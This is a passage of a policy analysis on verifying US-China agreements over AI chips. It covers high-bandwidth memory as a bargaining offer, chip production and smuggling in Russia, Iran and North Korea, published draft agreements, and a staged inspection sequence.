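High-bandwidth memory (HBM) would help Huawei make more of its own chips, so importing it does not conflict with self-reliance the way importing Nvidia's chips does. HBM is the main limit on Ascend production, the stockpile of foreign HBM is running out, and Beijing has already asked for access to it in trade talks. The offer would mostly compete with CXMT, whose first HBM3E is only now going into production. Beijing might limit imports to protect CXMT, as it limited H200s to protect Huawei, but this time Huawei would favor the imports.

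Epoch AI assumes the Ascend 950DTs made this year carry 96 gigabytes of HBM each. If a fifth of the HBM is lost in packaging, each finished chip uses 120 gigabytes. One million gigabytes of HBM would then add about 8,300 chips, or 4,200 H100e at 0.505 H100e per chip.

By the same figures, a dangerous amount of memory would be about 9.3 million gigabytes of HBM. That is enough for 77,000 Ascend 950DTs, equivalent to about 39,000 H100e, which could perform 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. At Epoch AI's low price of $15 a gigabyte, the memory would cost around $140 million, though China would be getting something it cannot legally buy with money alone.

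Supplying HBM to China would leave less for US chips, because HBM is scarce everywhere. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia will use 52% of the world's supply in 2026, and notes that Nvidia is lowering the memory specifications of next year's leading chip because of cost and shortage. The United States would also need cooperation from South Korea, home to the HBM makers SK Hynix and Samsung.

The most serious objection is that the offer would increase the capacity that the agreement is supposed to govern. If the agreement collapsed, China would keep every chip it had made with the memory. The offer could also help Chinese models catch up. Anthropic has argued, in a policy memo described by Domino Theory, that American and Chinese companies would then release products sooner and spend less time on safety.

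The objection is decisive against supplying the memory unconditionally. It is weaker if the memory goes only into chips that China declares and inspectors can check, because the United States would then learn about much more computing power than it had added. China's own chips will total close to 2 million H100e by the end of this year. Adding 150,000 H100e could be a good trade if China gave a reliable account of that whole stock in return.

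Memory makes this harder in one respect, because Huawei could put the foreign HBM into declared chips and use CXMT's for undeclared ones. Every declared chip would pass inspection, even though the American supply had freed CXMT's memory for the hidden chips. The memory account would therefore have to include imports and the production of both CXMT and XMC.

### Releasing memory in instalments

Instalments would limit what either side could lose by trusting the other. The two governments could arrange them like this:

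1. China declares its existing chips, unused dies and memory, and admits inspectors to one packaging plant.
2. Washington licenses a quarter's supply of HBM for that plant. The supplier records the stacks before they leave.
3. Inspectors compare the stacks the plant has used with the finished and failed packages, and register each finished chip.
4. If the account balances and the declared chips answer their checks, Washington licenses the next instalment. If it does not balance, deliveries stop until Huawei explains the difference.
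5. Later instalments grow as China opens more sites, and eventually go only to chips with the agreed feature.

Suppose each instalment were 9.3 million gigabytes. If China broke the agreement right after a delivery, it would gain enough memory for one extra training run of 10²⁶ operations. Four instalments over a year would still support about 309,000 Ascend 950DTs, or 156,000 H100e. That is more than the 121,000 H100e Epoch AI expects Huawei to make with Chinese HBM in 2026. By the same model, the four instalments would take up about 2% of the HBM available to Nvidia.

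Deliveries could begin years before the feature is ready. In the early stages, China would qualify for them by making declarations, admitting inspectors and accepting off-chip checks, which work on existing Ascends. Waiting until 2030 for new circuits would lose most of the offer's value, because Epoch AI's projections imply that Huawei's supply of Chinese HBM will grow more than sixfold between 2026 and 2028. Four instalments would exceed that supply this year but would increase it by less than a fifth in 2028.

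Huawei might try to stockpile memory in case deliveries stopped, as it did before the controls of December 2024. Inspectors could prevent this by requiring the plant to use each instalment before the next one arrived. Beijing would want protection in return, such as a fixed deadline for American objections and a neutral body to judge them. Otherwise an unrelated trade dispute, such as one over rare earths, could easily interrupt the supply. The Next Web reported after the May 2026 summit that the two governments were negotiating over chips and China's rare-earth controls together.

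### Tools, sanctions lists and foreign markets

Chipmaking tools would help China more than memory would, and for much longer. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process Nvidia will use for its next generation of chips. Epoch AI expects export controls to keep SMIC about that far behind for the rest of the decade. A machine sold in 2027 could still make undeclared chips in the 2030s, so even a well-verified agreement would hardly justify the sale. Spare parts and servicing for older machines are a more reasonable offer, since China needs them continually and inspectors would already be in the factories.

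Removing Huawei and SMIC from the Entity List would help them less than it seems, because the controls on HBM and on advanced chips and tools apply to China as a whole. They would still need licences for the products they most want, though removal would simplify ordinary purchases and give Beijing a visible success. Washington could instead start with a limited licence for each company that submitted to inspection, and expand it over time. This would keep the Entity List available as a penalty and avoid an endorsement of Huawei that few members of Congress would defend.

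Washington would give up little at present by accepting Huawei's Ascend chips in other countries, because Huawei cannot meet demand at home. The Commerce Department would withdraw its warning that using the chips may break American rules, on condition that exported Ascends carry the agreed identity and reporting functions. A few thousand of them in Malaysia or Egypt would let inspectors test these functions outside China. As Huawei's production grows, the offer would be worth more to the company, but Nvidia would lose more sales to it, so Beijing might ask for a promise that lasts beyond 2030.

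### Whether pressure helps

Washington could also threaten China with tighter controls if it refused to build in the features. A threat works only if the pressure stops when the other side complies. The bill that would block Blackwell sales for at least 18 months would make that harder, because an official can relax a licensing policy more easily than a statute. Wired-Gov's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that hardware controls will not by themselves prevent China from developing advanced AI.

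Critics add that pressure speeds up Chinese self-sufficiency. Rhodium Group says the American controls of October 2022 "turbocharged" China's drive to replace foreign technology. The controls also push developers onto Huawei's Ascend chips, which helps the company improve its software. Each year of controls may therefore weaken the threat of further controls.

The counterargument is that China's effort has not yet produced many chips. Feith, in an analysis for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, cites an estimate that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300s in 2026, against 6.89 million for the United States. That is 1% to 2% of the American total, even lower than Epoch AI's figure. He also says that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have complained publicly of shortages. Chinese companies have little reason to invent shortages, though they may exaggerate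 them to win permission for imports.

Both arguments can be right because they concern different periods. The controls increased Chinese investment soon after 2022, but new memory lines take years to produce good HBM. The shortage gives Washington leverage for now. Much of that leverage will be gone by 2028, whether or not the controls caused the investment. An American government that wants governance features in Chinese chips therefore has more to gain from negotiating while HBM is scarce than from waiting for China to weaken.

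More pressure without an offer could also make China less likely to build in the features. It would have no reason to reveal how many chips it had if the United States would use the number to find the next bottleneck to target.

### What Chinese scholars ask for

Chinese experts who write about cooperation emphasize equal standing more than supplies. Cai Cuihong, who helps lead an AI governance centre at Fudan University in Shanghai, argued in May 2026 that cooperation should be reciprocal and limited to high-risk subjects, and that China would not accept a passive role in technology reviews or compliance schemes defined by the United States alone. Her examples of reciprocal work, which include sharing safety incident reports and methods for testing models, would reveal far less than a counter inside a Huawei Ascend chip.

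The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance describes chips as a "long game" of export controls and import calculations. It expects China and the United States to build a shared understanding of their bottom lines before they settle their differences. Tsinghua University's CISS, a security-studies centre in Beijing, suggests that the two countries should see themselves as "co-risk bearers" instead of technological competitors, since neither can deal alone with a loss of control over advanced AI. It also reports that unofficial talks between Chinese and American experts have continued quietly for several years and included confidence-building measures.

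These are scholars' views, and none of them commits Beijing to inspections. But they suggest that identical duties on American chips would matter more to Beijing than their commercial value implies. If every Ascend had to report its identity and work, so would every Nvidia GPU and Google TPU above the same threshold, including those in the United States. Nvidia adds about 26 times as much computing power a year as Huawei, so Beijing would learn about a much larger fleet than it disclosed.

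The concession would burden the United States, because American companies would have to reveal how busy their data centres are. Nvidia's current location requirement applies only to certain cloud companies abroad. Without the concession, however, China would gain no assurance of American restraint, and R in the condition would be close to zero. Memory could then compensate China for some of its lost secrecy, but Beijing would be giving access to its chips in return while the larger fleet stayed unmonitored.

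### Reasons China already has

Some governance features would be useful to Beijing even if Washington offered nothing. Officials already ask companies to justify each H200 purchase, and a register of Ascends would let them ration domestic chips in a similar way. Usage reports could show which companies are hoarding idle chips. Attestation, which Chinese standards already recommend, would reassure cloud customers.

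A count from the chips would also help Beijing apply its proposed export controls on large models, because the count would be harder to falsify than a developer's own records.

A feature built for these purposes would report to Beijing, and China would still have to let a foreign verifier read some of the reports. But the engineering would already be done, at Huawei's expense, so Washington would need to compensate China only for the secrecy and freedom it lost by sharing the reports.

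## AI chip production in Russia, Iran and North Korea

Russia, Iran and North Korea depend on foreign factories for nearly all their AI computing power. Russia has capable chip designers, but its factories use manufacturing processes about two decades old. There is no public evidence that Iran or North Korea makes AI accelerators. All three countries matter to an agreement mainly as buyers, so controlling where China's chips go could achieve more than inspecting Russian factories.

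### Russian designs without a factory

Before 2022 Russian companies designed fairly modern processors and paid TSMC to make them. MCST, a Moscow firm, designs the Elbrus line, and Baikal Electronics designs processors based on Arm cores. Their best chips used TSMC's 28- and 16-nanometre processes. Both lines are general-purpose processors, which can work alongside AI accelerators but are poor substitutes for them.

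NTC Module, another Moscow designer, makes neural processors. Its 28-nanometre NM6408 chip has a theoretical peak of about half a trillion 32-bit operations a second. It would take about 1,900 of them to match the 16-bit speed of one H100.

TSMC stopped supplying Russian customers after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. British sanctions that May also cut MCST and Baikal off from new Arm licences. The companies still have their designs, but to make the chips at a Russian factory, they would have to redo much of the layout, because engineers draw a chip's layout for one factory's process.

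In November 2026, Sberbank, Russia's largest bank and the developer of the GigaChat models, presented a prototype processor that uses light for part of the arithmetic. The chip performs more than a trillion operations a second, according to Kommersant's *«Сбер» разработал собственный чип для ИИ-вычислений* (2026). If those operations are comparable to an H100's, about a thousand prototypes would equal one H100.

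### What Russian factories can make

The most advanced chip process in mass production in Russia is 90 nanometres, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russia revs up microchip production*. Mikron, based in Zelenograd near Moscow, licensed the process from the European chipmaker STMicroelectronics in 2010. ZeptoBars' *Mikron 1663RU1* (2015) identifies the first 90-nanometre product to reach commercial customers as a memory chip, and attributes the slow start to small production volumes and scarce funding. Ukrainska Pravda's *Leap into past* (2024) reports that a later deal with STMicroelectronics for 65-nanometre chips stalled in 2014, when Western governments imposed sanctions over Crimea.

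A second large Russian factory would increase chip output but would not introduce a finer process. *В России запустят крупную фабрику мощностью 15 тыс. пластин в месяц* (Dexter, 2026) describes a plant for 15,000 wafers a month at 250 and 130 nanometres, with a 90-nanometre process still in development. Its owner, NM-Tech, hopes to reach full capacity in 2028, according to the Russian technology site CNews.

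The government is also paying for Russian lithography machines, which engineers in Zelenograd are developing with the Belarusian company Planar.

| Process | Progress by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| 350 nm | First production machine due to reach its customer in December |
| 130 nm | Prototype built; acceptance tests due to finish by the end of the year, deliveries planned from 2027 |
| 90 nm | Specification ready; the industry ministry is choosing a contractor |

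In September, industry minister Anton Alikhanov gave the dates for the 130-nanometre tests and the status of the 90-nanometre machine, according to РИА Новости's *Алиханов рассказал о разработке российского литографа на 130 нанометров* (2026). The 350-nanometre machine can expose up to 43 wafers an hour and takes about 18 months to build, Dexter reports. Each patterned layer of a chip needs its own exposure. At 25 exposures per wafer, a machine running without a break would finish about 1,200 wafers a month, so a factory of NM-Tech's size would need a dozen machines.

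These machines will mostly replace foreign equipment that Russia already uses. Smugglers have reportedly brought in old ASML scanners, the best of which can print 90-nanometre circuits, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia on track to manufacture 28nm chips in domestic fabs by 2030*.

Russia's official chipmaking targets have been unreliable. A roadmap from October 2023 set targets of 28-nanometre mass production by 2028 and 14-nanometre chips by 2030. By May 2026, the 2030 target had been relaxed to 65 nanometres, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia's Sberbank wants Chinese chips for its GigaChat AI*. Planners still want three more factories by 2031, including one for 14-nanometre chips, CNews reported in October.

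### Matching 1,000 H100s with 90-nanometre chips

A 2006 Nvidia graphics card gives a rough idea of what Mikron's process could achieve. The GeForce 8800 GTX used a 90-nanometre chip with 681 million transistors on 484 square millimetres, or about 1.4 million per square millimetre. Nvidia's A100, made on a TSMC process broadly comparable to SMIC's 7-nanometre class, has about 66 million per square millimetre, 47 times as many.

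The table shows how many chips of each generation would match the peak speed of 1,000 H100s, and how much electricity they would draw, excluding cooling.

| Process | Example | Chips needed | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | GeForce 8800 GTX (2006) | 2.9 million | 440 MW |
| 28 nm | GeForce GTX Titan X (2015) | 150,000 | 37 MW |
| 7 nm | A100 (2020) | 3,200 | 1.3 MW |
| 4 nm class | H100 (2022) | 1,000 | 0.7 MW |

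The estimates in the first two rows are pessimistic, because those cards did 32-bit arithmetic and Nvidia did not design them for AI. A modern design would perform better on the same process. An A100 has as many transistors as 80 of the 2006 chips, and an H100 is 3.2 times as fast as an A100. If Russian engineers used each transistor as productively as Nvidia did in the A100, at a similar clock speed, they would need about 250 chips to match one H100. Reaching 1,000 H100e would therefore take about 250,000 chips, drawing roughly 40 megawatts.

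Russia could probably make that many dies. About 45 dies of this size fit on a 200-millimetre wafer, so if half of them worked, a factory processing 15,000 wafers a month would produce about 340,000 working dies a month. It would need about eight and a half months to make enough for the pessimistic design and less than a month for the optimistic one.

But 1,000 H100e is far less than the roughly 39,000 H100e needed to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. Even with the optimistic design, a run of that size would require ten million chips (about two and a half years of the factory's entire output) and 1.5 gigawatts of power. The pessimistic design would require 28 years of output and 17 gigawatts. Both estimates leave out memory and the problem of getting millions of slow chips to exchange results.

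### How Russia obtains accelerators

Smuggled Western chips are the best-documented source. The Finnish broadcaster Yle found in customs data that Russian companies had bought more than €100 million of Nvidia products since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine (RBC-Ukraine, *Russia purchased more than €100 million worth of Nvidia chips*). More than 300 companies in countries including the United Arab Emirates, Thailand, Serbia and China supplied them. Faisal (2026), in *Over $108 Million in Nvidia Chips Reached Russia Despite Sanctions*, adds that most made only one delivery and that Western governments have since sanctioned nearly 80 of them.

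If every euro had been spent on H100s at about $30,000 each, Russia would have received 3,600. The true number is lower because the total also covers other Nvidia products. Ukrainian intelligence found one of these other products, a small Jetson Orin computing module, in a Russian cruise missile.

Other routes may have carried more chips. Zuhair's *Russia Is Reportedly Getting Access To NVIDIA's High-End AI Chips* describes one through an Indian pharmaceutical company. Bloomberg broke that story in 2024 and counted 1,111 high-end Dell servers. Each can hold eight accelerators, so the shipments could have contained up to 8,900. Adding the two figures gives at most about 12,500 H100e, or 2% of what Epoch AI estimates smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. If gathered in one place, those chips could perform 10²⁵ operations in 100 days but not 10²⁶.

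Chinese accelerators could soon become more important to Russia. In May 2026, during President Putin's visit to Beijing, Sberbank's chief executive, German Gref, said he hoped to use Chinese chips for GigaChat, Reuters reported. Huawei's Ascend 950 was the most likely candidate, but ByteDance alone had ordered $5.6 billion worth. Sberbank already uses some Chinese accelerators, though neither side has confirmed an Ascend 950 sale. In November, CNews' *Россия ищет замену Nvidia* described Russian buyers as suffering from "chip hunger" and compared Chinese alternatives to Nvidia.

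Gref blames the shortage for a lag of about six months behind Chinese models, according to the radio station Govorit Moskva. He has an interest in saying so, because his bank wants more chips. Huawei could end the shortage by supplying about 77,000 Ascend 950PRs, roughly 10% of the 750,000 it aims to make this year. These would give Russia the 39,000 H100e that its own factories could not produce soon enough to be useful.

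Rented computing is harder to measure because it leaves no customs record. The American rule of 19 November 2026 also covers customers from Russia, Iran and North Korea, but only if they rent more than about 760 H100s. A customer renting just under that number could perform about 2 × 10²⁴ operations in 100 days. Sanctions make most Western cloud companies unwilling to serve Sberbank anyway, so it is more likely to rent from Chinese ones.

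Documented evidence suggests that smuggling has supplied the most chips so far. But it is the channel least likely to grow quickly because it depends on hundreds of intermediaries, whereas Beijing could release tens of thousands of Huawei Ascend chips with a single decision.

### Iran and North Korea

Iran has university chip designers and a state defence group, Iran Electronics Industries, that makes electronic components. It has no well-documented AI accelerator and no known factory that could make a competitive one. The Simorgh supercomputer, which Iran unveiled in 2021, had an announced speed of 0.56 quadrillion operations a second, which about eight H100s could match at 64-bit precision. Iran may have imported much more computing power since then, but nobody has published a count comparable to Yle's for Russia.

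Outsiders know even less about North Korea. It built a pilot plant for integrated circuits in the 1980s with help from the United Nations Development Programme, but what process its factories use today is unknown. Its researchers publish papers on machine learning, but they could have produced them with a few consumer graphics cards. Evidence became scarcer in 2024, when Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that investigated breaches of sanctions on North Korea.

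North Korea can afford to buy AI chips. A thousand H100s cost around $30 million, and the FBI blames North Korean hackers for stealing about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025. Buying a thousand chips would take only a few shipments. According to Fortune (2026), the smuggling cases American investigators have broken up include alleged attempts to smuggle ten supercomputers with H100s and, separately, 50 H200s.

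Epoch AI found no significant sales of Huawei's Ascend chips outside China, a finding that covers Iran and North Korea. But American prosecutors have accused Huawei of concealing earlier business involving telecommunications equipment in both countries, so a future Ascend sale there would be consistent with its alleged past conduct.

### A Chinese duty to control re-exports

China's draft export catalogue of October 2026 does not cover finished chips. An agreement could fill that gap by requiring Beijing to do four things:

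- license exports of accelerators above an agreed size, including Nvidia chips that leave China
- record each chip's identity and buyer, and require permission for resale
- make Huawei withhold software updates and spare parts from diverted chips
- make Chinese cloud companies identify large foreign customers

The second and third duties would give Huawei a reason to know where its chips are, and could start with the identifiers Chinese standards already recommend. Covering Nvidia chips matters because some of the ones that reach Russia have passed through China. The duty would still not cover shipments from Thailand or the Emirates, which only those governments and Washington can stop.

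China's record on drone parts is discouraging. In 2023, Beijing banned their transfer to Russia for military use, yet Nordsint and The Insider (2026) found a network of Chinese companies still willing to sell them. Nordsint's investigators posed as a Russian buyer and said openly that the parts were for military production.

AI accelerators should be easier to control than drone parts. Huawei makes about 80% of China's accelerators, while many small companies make drone motors and cameras. A large cluster also needs installation, then years of replacement parts and software fixes, so a seller could find out who was using its chips if it wanted to. A few hundred chips in an ordinary freight shipment would still be hard to stop.

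Location checks would help with Russia but hardly at all with North Korea. Moscow is more than 3,000 kilometres from the nearest Chinese territory, so a signal from a server in China would take at least 30 milliseconds to reach Moscow and return. Pyongyang is less than 200 kilometres from the Chinese border city of Dandong, and the round trip would take about two milliseconds. A chip in Pyongyang could therefore respond as quickly as one in north-eastern China, so inspectors would have to confirm in person that chips sold near the border were still there.

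Beijing has some reasons to accept the duty. Chinese companies want every Ascend chip that Huawei can make, and exports to sanctioned buyers risk American penalties. The rare-earth rules that Beijing announced in October 2025, and later suspended, are also a precedent for controlling resale abroad. But Putin and Xi signed a declaration in May 2026 calling for closer cooperation on AI, and Ahmed (2026), in *While the U.S. flip-flops on chip sanctions, China is building its own*, argues that American controls are creating the conditions for a Sino-Russian chip trade. A general licensing rule that named no country would be easier for Beijing to defend to Moscow than a ban on sales to Russia.

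Inspecting Mikron would be a poor use of the same diplomatic effort. Russia would want something in return, and the factory would need years to match one shipment of Huawei's Ascend chips.

### What would make Russian factories matter

Chinese help could change that judgement. Element, which makes about half of Russia's microelectronics, plans a factory in Tatarstan for 55- to 40-nanometre chips and has found "technology donors" in China, according to CNews' *«Элемент» строит современный завод по производству чипов 55-40 нм* (2026). Sberbank, which is seeking Chinese accelerators, owns 49.8% of Element. The factory would move to 28 nanometres five years after it opens, according to Dexter's *В России планируют производство 28-нанометровых чипов* (2026). That would probably not happen before the early 2030s.

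A run of 10²⁶ operations would still take nearly six million 28-nanometre chips like the Titan X, but a run of 10²⁴ would take only about 58,000, drawing 15 megawatts. If an agreement set its limit that low, a Russian factory making 28-nanometre chips would need monitoring, and so would the Chinese companies that equipped it.

Russia could produce AI chips sooner by importing unpackaged Ascend dies and high-bandwidth memory, because it would then need only a packaging plant. A Chinese export duty should therefore cover dies, memory, chipmaking tools and process designs as well as finished accelerators.

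## What a US–China arrangement covering both sides' chips would contain

A workable arrangement would probably begin with both countries counting their chips and admitting inspectors to a few data centres. Factory checks and features built into the chips would come later. The two governments have started talking about AI risks, but the terms they have published do not mention chips, and the detailed drafts of an arrangement all come from researchers.

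### The talks so far

Presidents Trump and Xi have met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. Technology hardly appeared in the public results of the first meeting. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* notes that neither government's summary explicitly mentioned technology competition between the two countries. The meeting produced a joint trade board, but CFR's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* concludes that the board will probably deal with "non-sensitive goods" and leave out advanced chips, AI and export controls.

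The first official talks of Trump's second term devoted only to AI followed in September. Chen (2026), in *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead the American side. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, described the talks on 24 September, just after they took place. The next day, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

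*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' versions of the agreement. They are nearly identical, though the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name, and China's State Council calls it AI. Neither version defines an incident, and Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) notes that it is unclear how serious one would have to be to qualify. The governments also haven't said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

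Bessent gave more detail on the dialogue's agenda on 10 November. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command. Both subjects concern models rather than the hardware that runs them.

Accounts of the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November differ more. Trump said the leaders had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) gives the phrase as "minimum guardrails". Trump also warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

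The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi asked for closer coordination on AI safety so that the technology always stays under human control. A day later, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xinhua's account does not mention that agreement.

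It is unclear whether the dialogue round planned for November took place. Chips have so far been a source of friction between the two governments. The American rule on rented chips took effect the day the leaders met in Shenzhen, and analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) list the new curbs among the main threats to better relations.

The dialogue could still take up chips, but it would need different officials. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that the leaders' support will produce "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can set thresholds and authorise the next steps. The US Treasury leads the talks for the American side, but the Commerce Department has most of the expertise on chips. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that China's industry ministry and planning agency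 had only a supporting role in earlier AI talks.

### How published drafts treat Chinese production

The most complete draft of such an arrangement is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025. It would apply the same rules to Chinese and American chips. The United States and China would be the first members of its executive council, and each could also run its own checks on the other.

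The MIRI draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Governments would gather their chips into monitored sites, where inspectors would at first have continuous physical access. An owner could keep up to 16 H100e together elsewhere. At 30% utilisation, these would need 24 days to perform 10²² operations and more than six years to perform 10²⁴, too long to make a banned run on their own useful.

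These limits are strict. DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, four times the proposed maximum. The MIRI researchers acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist and that the United States would give up its lead in AI under it.

The draft would also halt production at any chip factory that inspectors cannot monitor, so China would have to admit inspectors to SMIC's factories or stop making Ascend chips there.

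Baker and colleagues rely less on any single check, because their scheme has six layers. One uses security features in the chips, two use separate devices attached to the chips, and three depend on people, such as whistleblowers. An inspector who distrusted Huawei's circuits would still have the other five layers. Koopmanschap and Barten classify the scheme as including production tracking but not fab inspections. China might therefore be able to hand over SMIC's production records without opening its production lines, and verifiers would check those records against the chips they found in data centres.

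According to the same comparison, *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) includes fab inspections as well as production tracking, so applying its approach to a US–China agreement would require giving inspectors access to SMIC's fabs.

How much Chinese production matters depends on the limit an agreement sets. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would ban training above a fixed size: the MIRI draft and the proposals by Al Ramiah and colleagues, Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre.

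| Ban on training above | Proposal | H100e needed to reach it in 100 days | Share of Huawei's 2026 output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | MIRI draft | 390 | 0.04% |
| 10²⁵ operations | Al Ramiah and colleagues | 3,900 | 0.4% |
| 10²⁷ operations | Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | 386,000 | 44% |

Breaking the strictest ban would take fewer than 800 Ascend 950s, while breaking the loosest would take nearly half the computing power Huawei produces this year and would be hard to hide.

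The two proposals with the highest limit also cap how fast a group of chips may compute. Miotti and colleagues set this cap at the equivalent of about 10,000 H100s, and Aguirre sets it at about 100,000. DeepSeek's planned site in Inner Mongolia, equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, would exceed the first cap but not the second.

Koopmanschap and Barten do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement, or what should happen after one of them detects a violation.

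### Four designs

An arrangement could take one of four basic forms, or combine several of them.

| Design | Who declares what | Who inspects | Earliest start | How a violation would show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western chips only, with an allowance for Chinese ones | Owners in both countries declare Nvidia, AMD and other Western chips | Each government, or a neutral body, at sites with Western chips | Months after agreement | A declared Western chip stops responding; misuse of an Ascend would not show |
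| Declarations with off-chip verification | Both governments declare all AI chips and their locations | Joint or neutral teams at data centres | Counts at once; monitoring of workloads after a year or more of trials | Chips are missing, or power use and data traffic do not fit the declared work |
| Jointly specified features with fab checks | Both governments also declare factory output and chip identities | Joint or neutral teams at fabs, packaging plants and data centres | About 2030 for new circuits in Ascends | A chip's report fails its checks, or a factory's materials do not match its output |
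| Caps or halts on production | Both governments declare output, unfinished wafers and stocks of parts | Teams at fabs and memory plants, with satellite and power monitoring | A halt at once; a cap after inspectors have set up accounts | Output exceeds the cap, or a closed production line uses power and materials |

The Western-only design is the quickest because Nvidia already has a tool for checking its chips. To make it fair, the two governments would have to estimate how many Chinese chips exist and let the United States exempt the same amount of computing power from monitoring. Each side would have close to 2 million H100e of unmonitored computing power at the end of 2026, and this allowance would have to grow by roughly a million a year, so the design could not enforce a limit on training.

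An arrangement based on declarations and off-chip verification would cover Huawei's Ascend chips without requiring Huawei to change them. Chip counting could start immediately, but Scher and Thiergart expect most other verification methods to need years of research. The main weakness is that nobody would be monitoring undeclared chips.

Jointly specified chip features would reduce the number of inspectors needed at data centres, but only after the two countries had agreed on a design and opened their factories. If they delayed an agreement until these features were ready, older Chinese chips equivalent to several million H100s would be unmonitored in 2030.

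Production limits would stop the problem from growing. Only two of the eight proposals, the MIRI draft and the one by Al Ramiah and colleagues, would cap chip production. A complete halt is normally easier to verify than a cap, because a closed factory uses hardly any power or materials. SMIC is an exception because it makes phone chips on the same machines as Ascends. If it stopped making only Ascends, the factory would look just as busy from outside. Inspectors would have to check what was on the wafers, or China would have to stop making advanced phone chips too.

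Stopping the production of high-bandwidth memory would not solve this, because the Ascend 950PR probably uses a more ordinary type.

Off-chip verification is the best of the four designs to start with, because it applies to both countries' existing chips and produces the counts that the other three need.

### Why equal rules would have unequal effects

The United States has many more chips than China, so an identical cap would restrict it far more. Suppose the American side has 14 million H100e and the Chinese side has 1.8 million. The first figure is 70% of ChinaTalk's world total of about 20 million, because the five largest American owners hold roughly that share. The second is ChinaTalk's count of the computing power inside China. Both totals have grown since the spring, but they are good enough for an example.

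| Rule for each country | Effect on the United States | Effect on China |
|---|---|---|
| Own no more than 3 million H100e | Gives up 11 million (79%) | Gives up nothing and can add 1.2 million |
| Own no more than 1 million H100e | Gives up 13 million (93%) | Gives up 0.8 million (44%) |
| Retire half of all chips | Gives up 7 million (50%) | Gives up 0.9 million (50%) |
| Keep no more than 39,000 H100e unmonitored | Opens 99.7% of its chips to monitoring | Opens 97.8% of its chips to monitoring |

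Washington would almost certainly reject the first two rules. Under the first, China could carry on as before for about a year while American companies shut down most of their data centres. Beijing would have good reason to reject the third, which would fix the American advantage at nearly eight to one.

A production cap would be just as uneven. If each country's designers could produce only 1 million H100-equivalents a year, Nvidia alone would have to cut its 2026 output by 96%, and Chinese designers would have to cut theirs by about 9%.

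The rule on unmonitored chips treats the two sides most alike. Neither would have to destroy anything, and each would keep just enough unmonitored computing power to perform 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. But both would have to open nearly all their chips to inspection, and the same number of inspections would expose China more.

Suppose the United States had 200 large data centres, China had 40, and each government could make 20 visits a year. American inspectors could see half of China's sites each year, while Chinese inspectors could see a tenth of the American ones. The difference is greater for factories. A few visits to SMIC, CXMT and XMC would cover most of what goes into Ascend chips, but most of Nvidia's chips and memory are made in Taiwan and South Korea, where the United States has no authority to admit inspectors.

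A fairer rule would give each side the same chance of detecting the same violation. Suppose each country had secretly moved 39,000 H100e of its declared chips to a hidden site, and inspectors looked for chips picked at random from the declared list. Treating each H100e as one chip, the sampling formula used for factory checks gives the number they would have to look for to have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing:

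- United States: 39,000 of 14 million is 0.28%, which requires 1,074 checks
- China: 39,000 of 1.8 million is 2.2%, which requires 137 checks

American companies would therefore face about eight times as many checks as Chinese ones. They would probably complain, but the burden would be proportional to the number of chips. China could also answer the charge that inspections mainly serve American intelligence.

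### A possible sequence

The MIRI draft includes a staged path to its final rules. A slower sequence could have five stages, with limits that a wider range of officials might accept. The dates below assume that negotiations begin in early 2027.

| Stage | Possible start | Condition for moving to the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Exchange counts of chips | 2027 | Each total agrees with sales and production records, or the government explains the difference |
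| 2. Inspect one data centre in each country | Late 2027 | Inspectors find the chips they sample, and neither host discovers a leak of secrets |
| 3. Limit the size of training runs, with off-chip checks | 2028 | The monitors catch training that inspectors run as a test |
| 4. Check production at fabs | 2029 | The accounts balance for a year, to within an agreed amount of computing power |
| 5. Require reporting features in new chips | About 2030 | No further stage; older chips stay under off-chip checks until their owners retire them |

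**Counting chips.** Beijing's best reason to refuse a count is that the United States could use a list of sites to choose targets for sanctions, sabotage or military attack. The governments could avoid most of that risk by exchanging only totals at first. Each government would also hand over a fingerprint for each of its data centres, computed from the site's details and a secret random number. The fingerprint would reveal nothing about the site, but it would prevent the government from changing the details later without being caught. If inspectors chose to check a fingerprint, the government would disclose the site's details and the random number, and the inspectors would confirm that these produced the same fingerprint.

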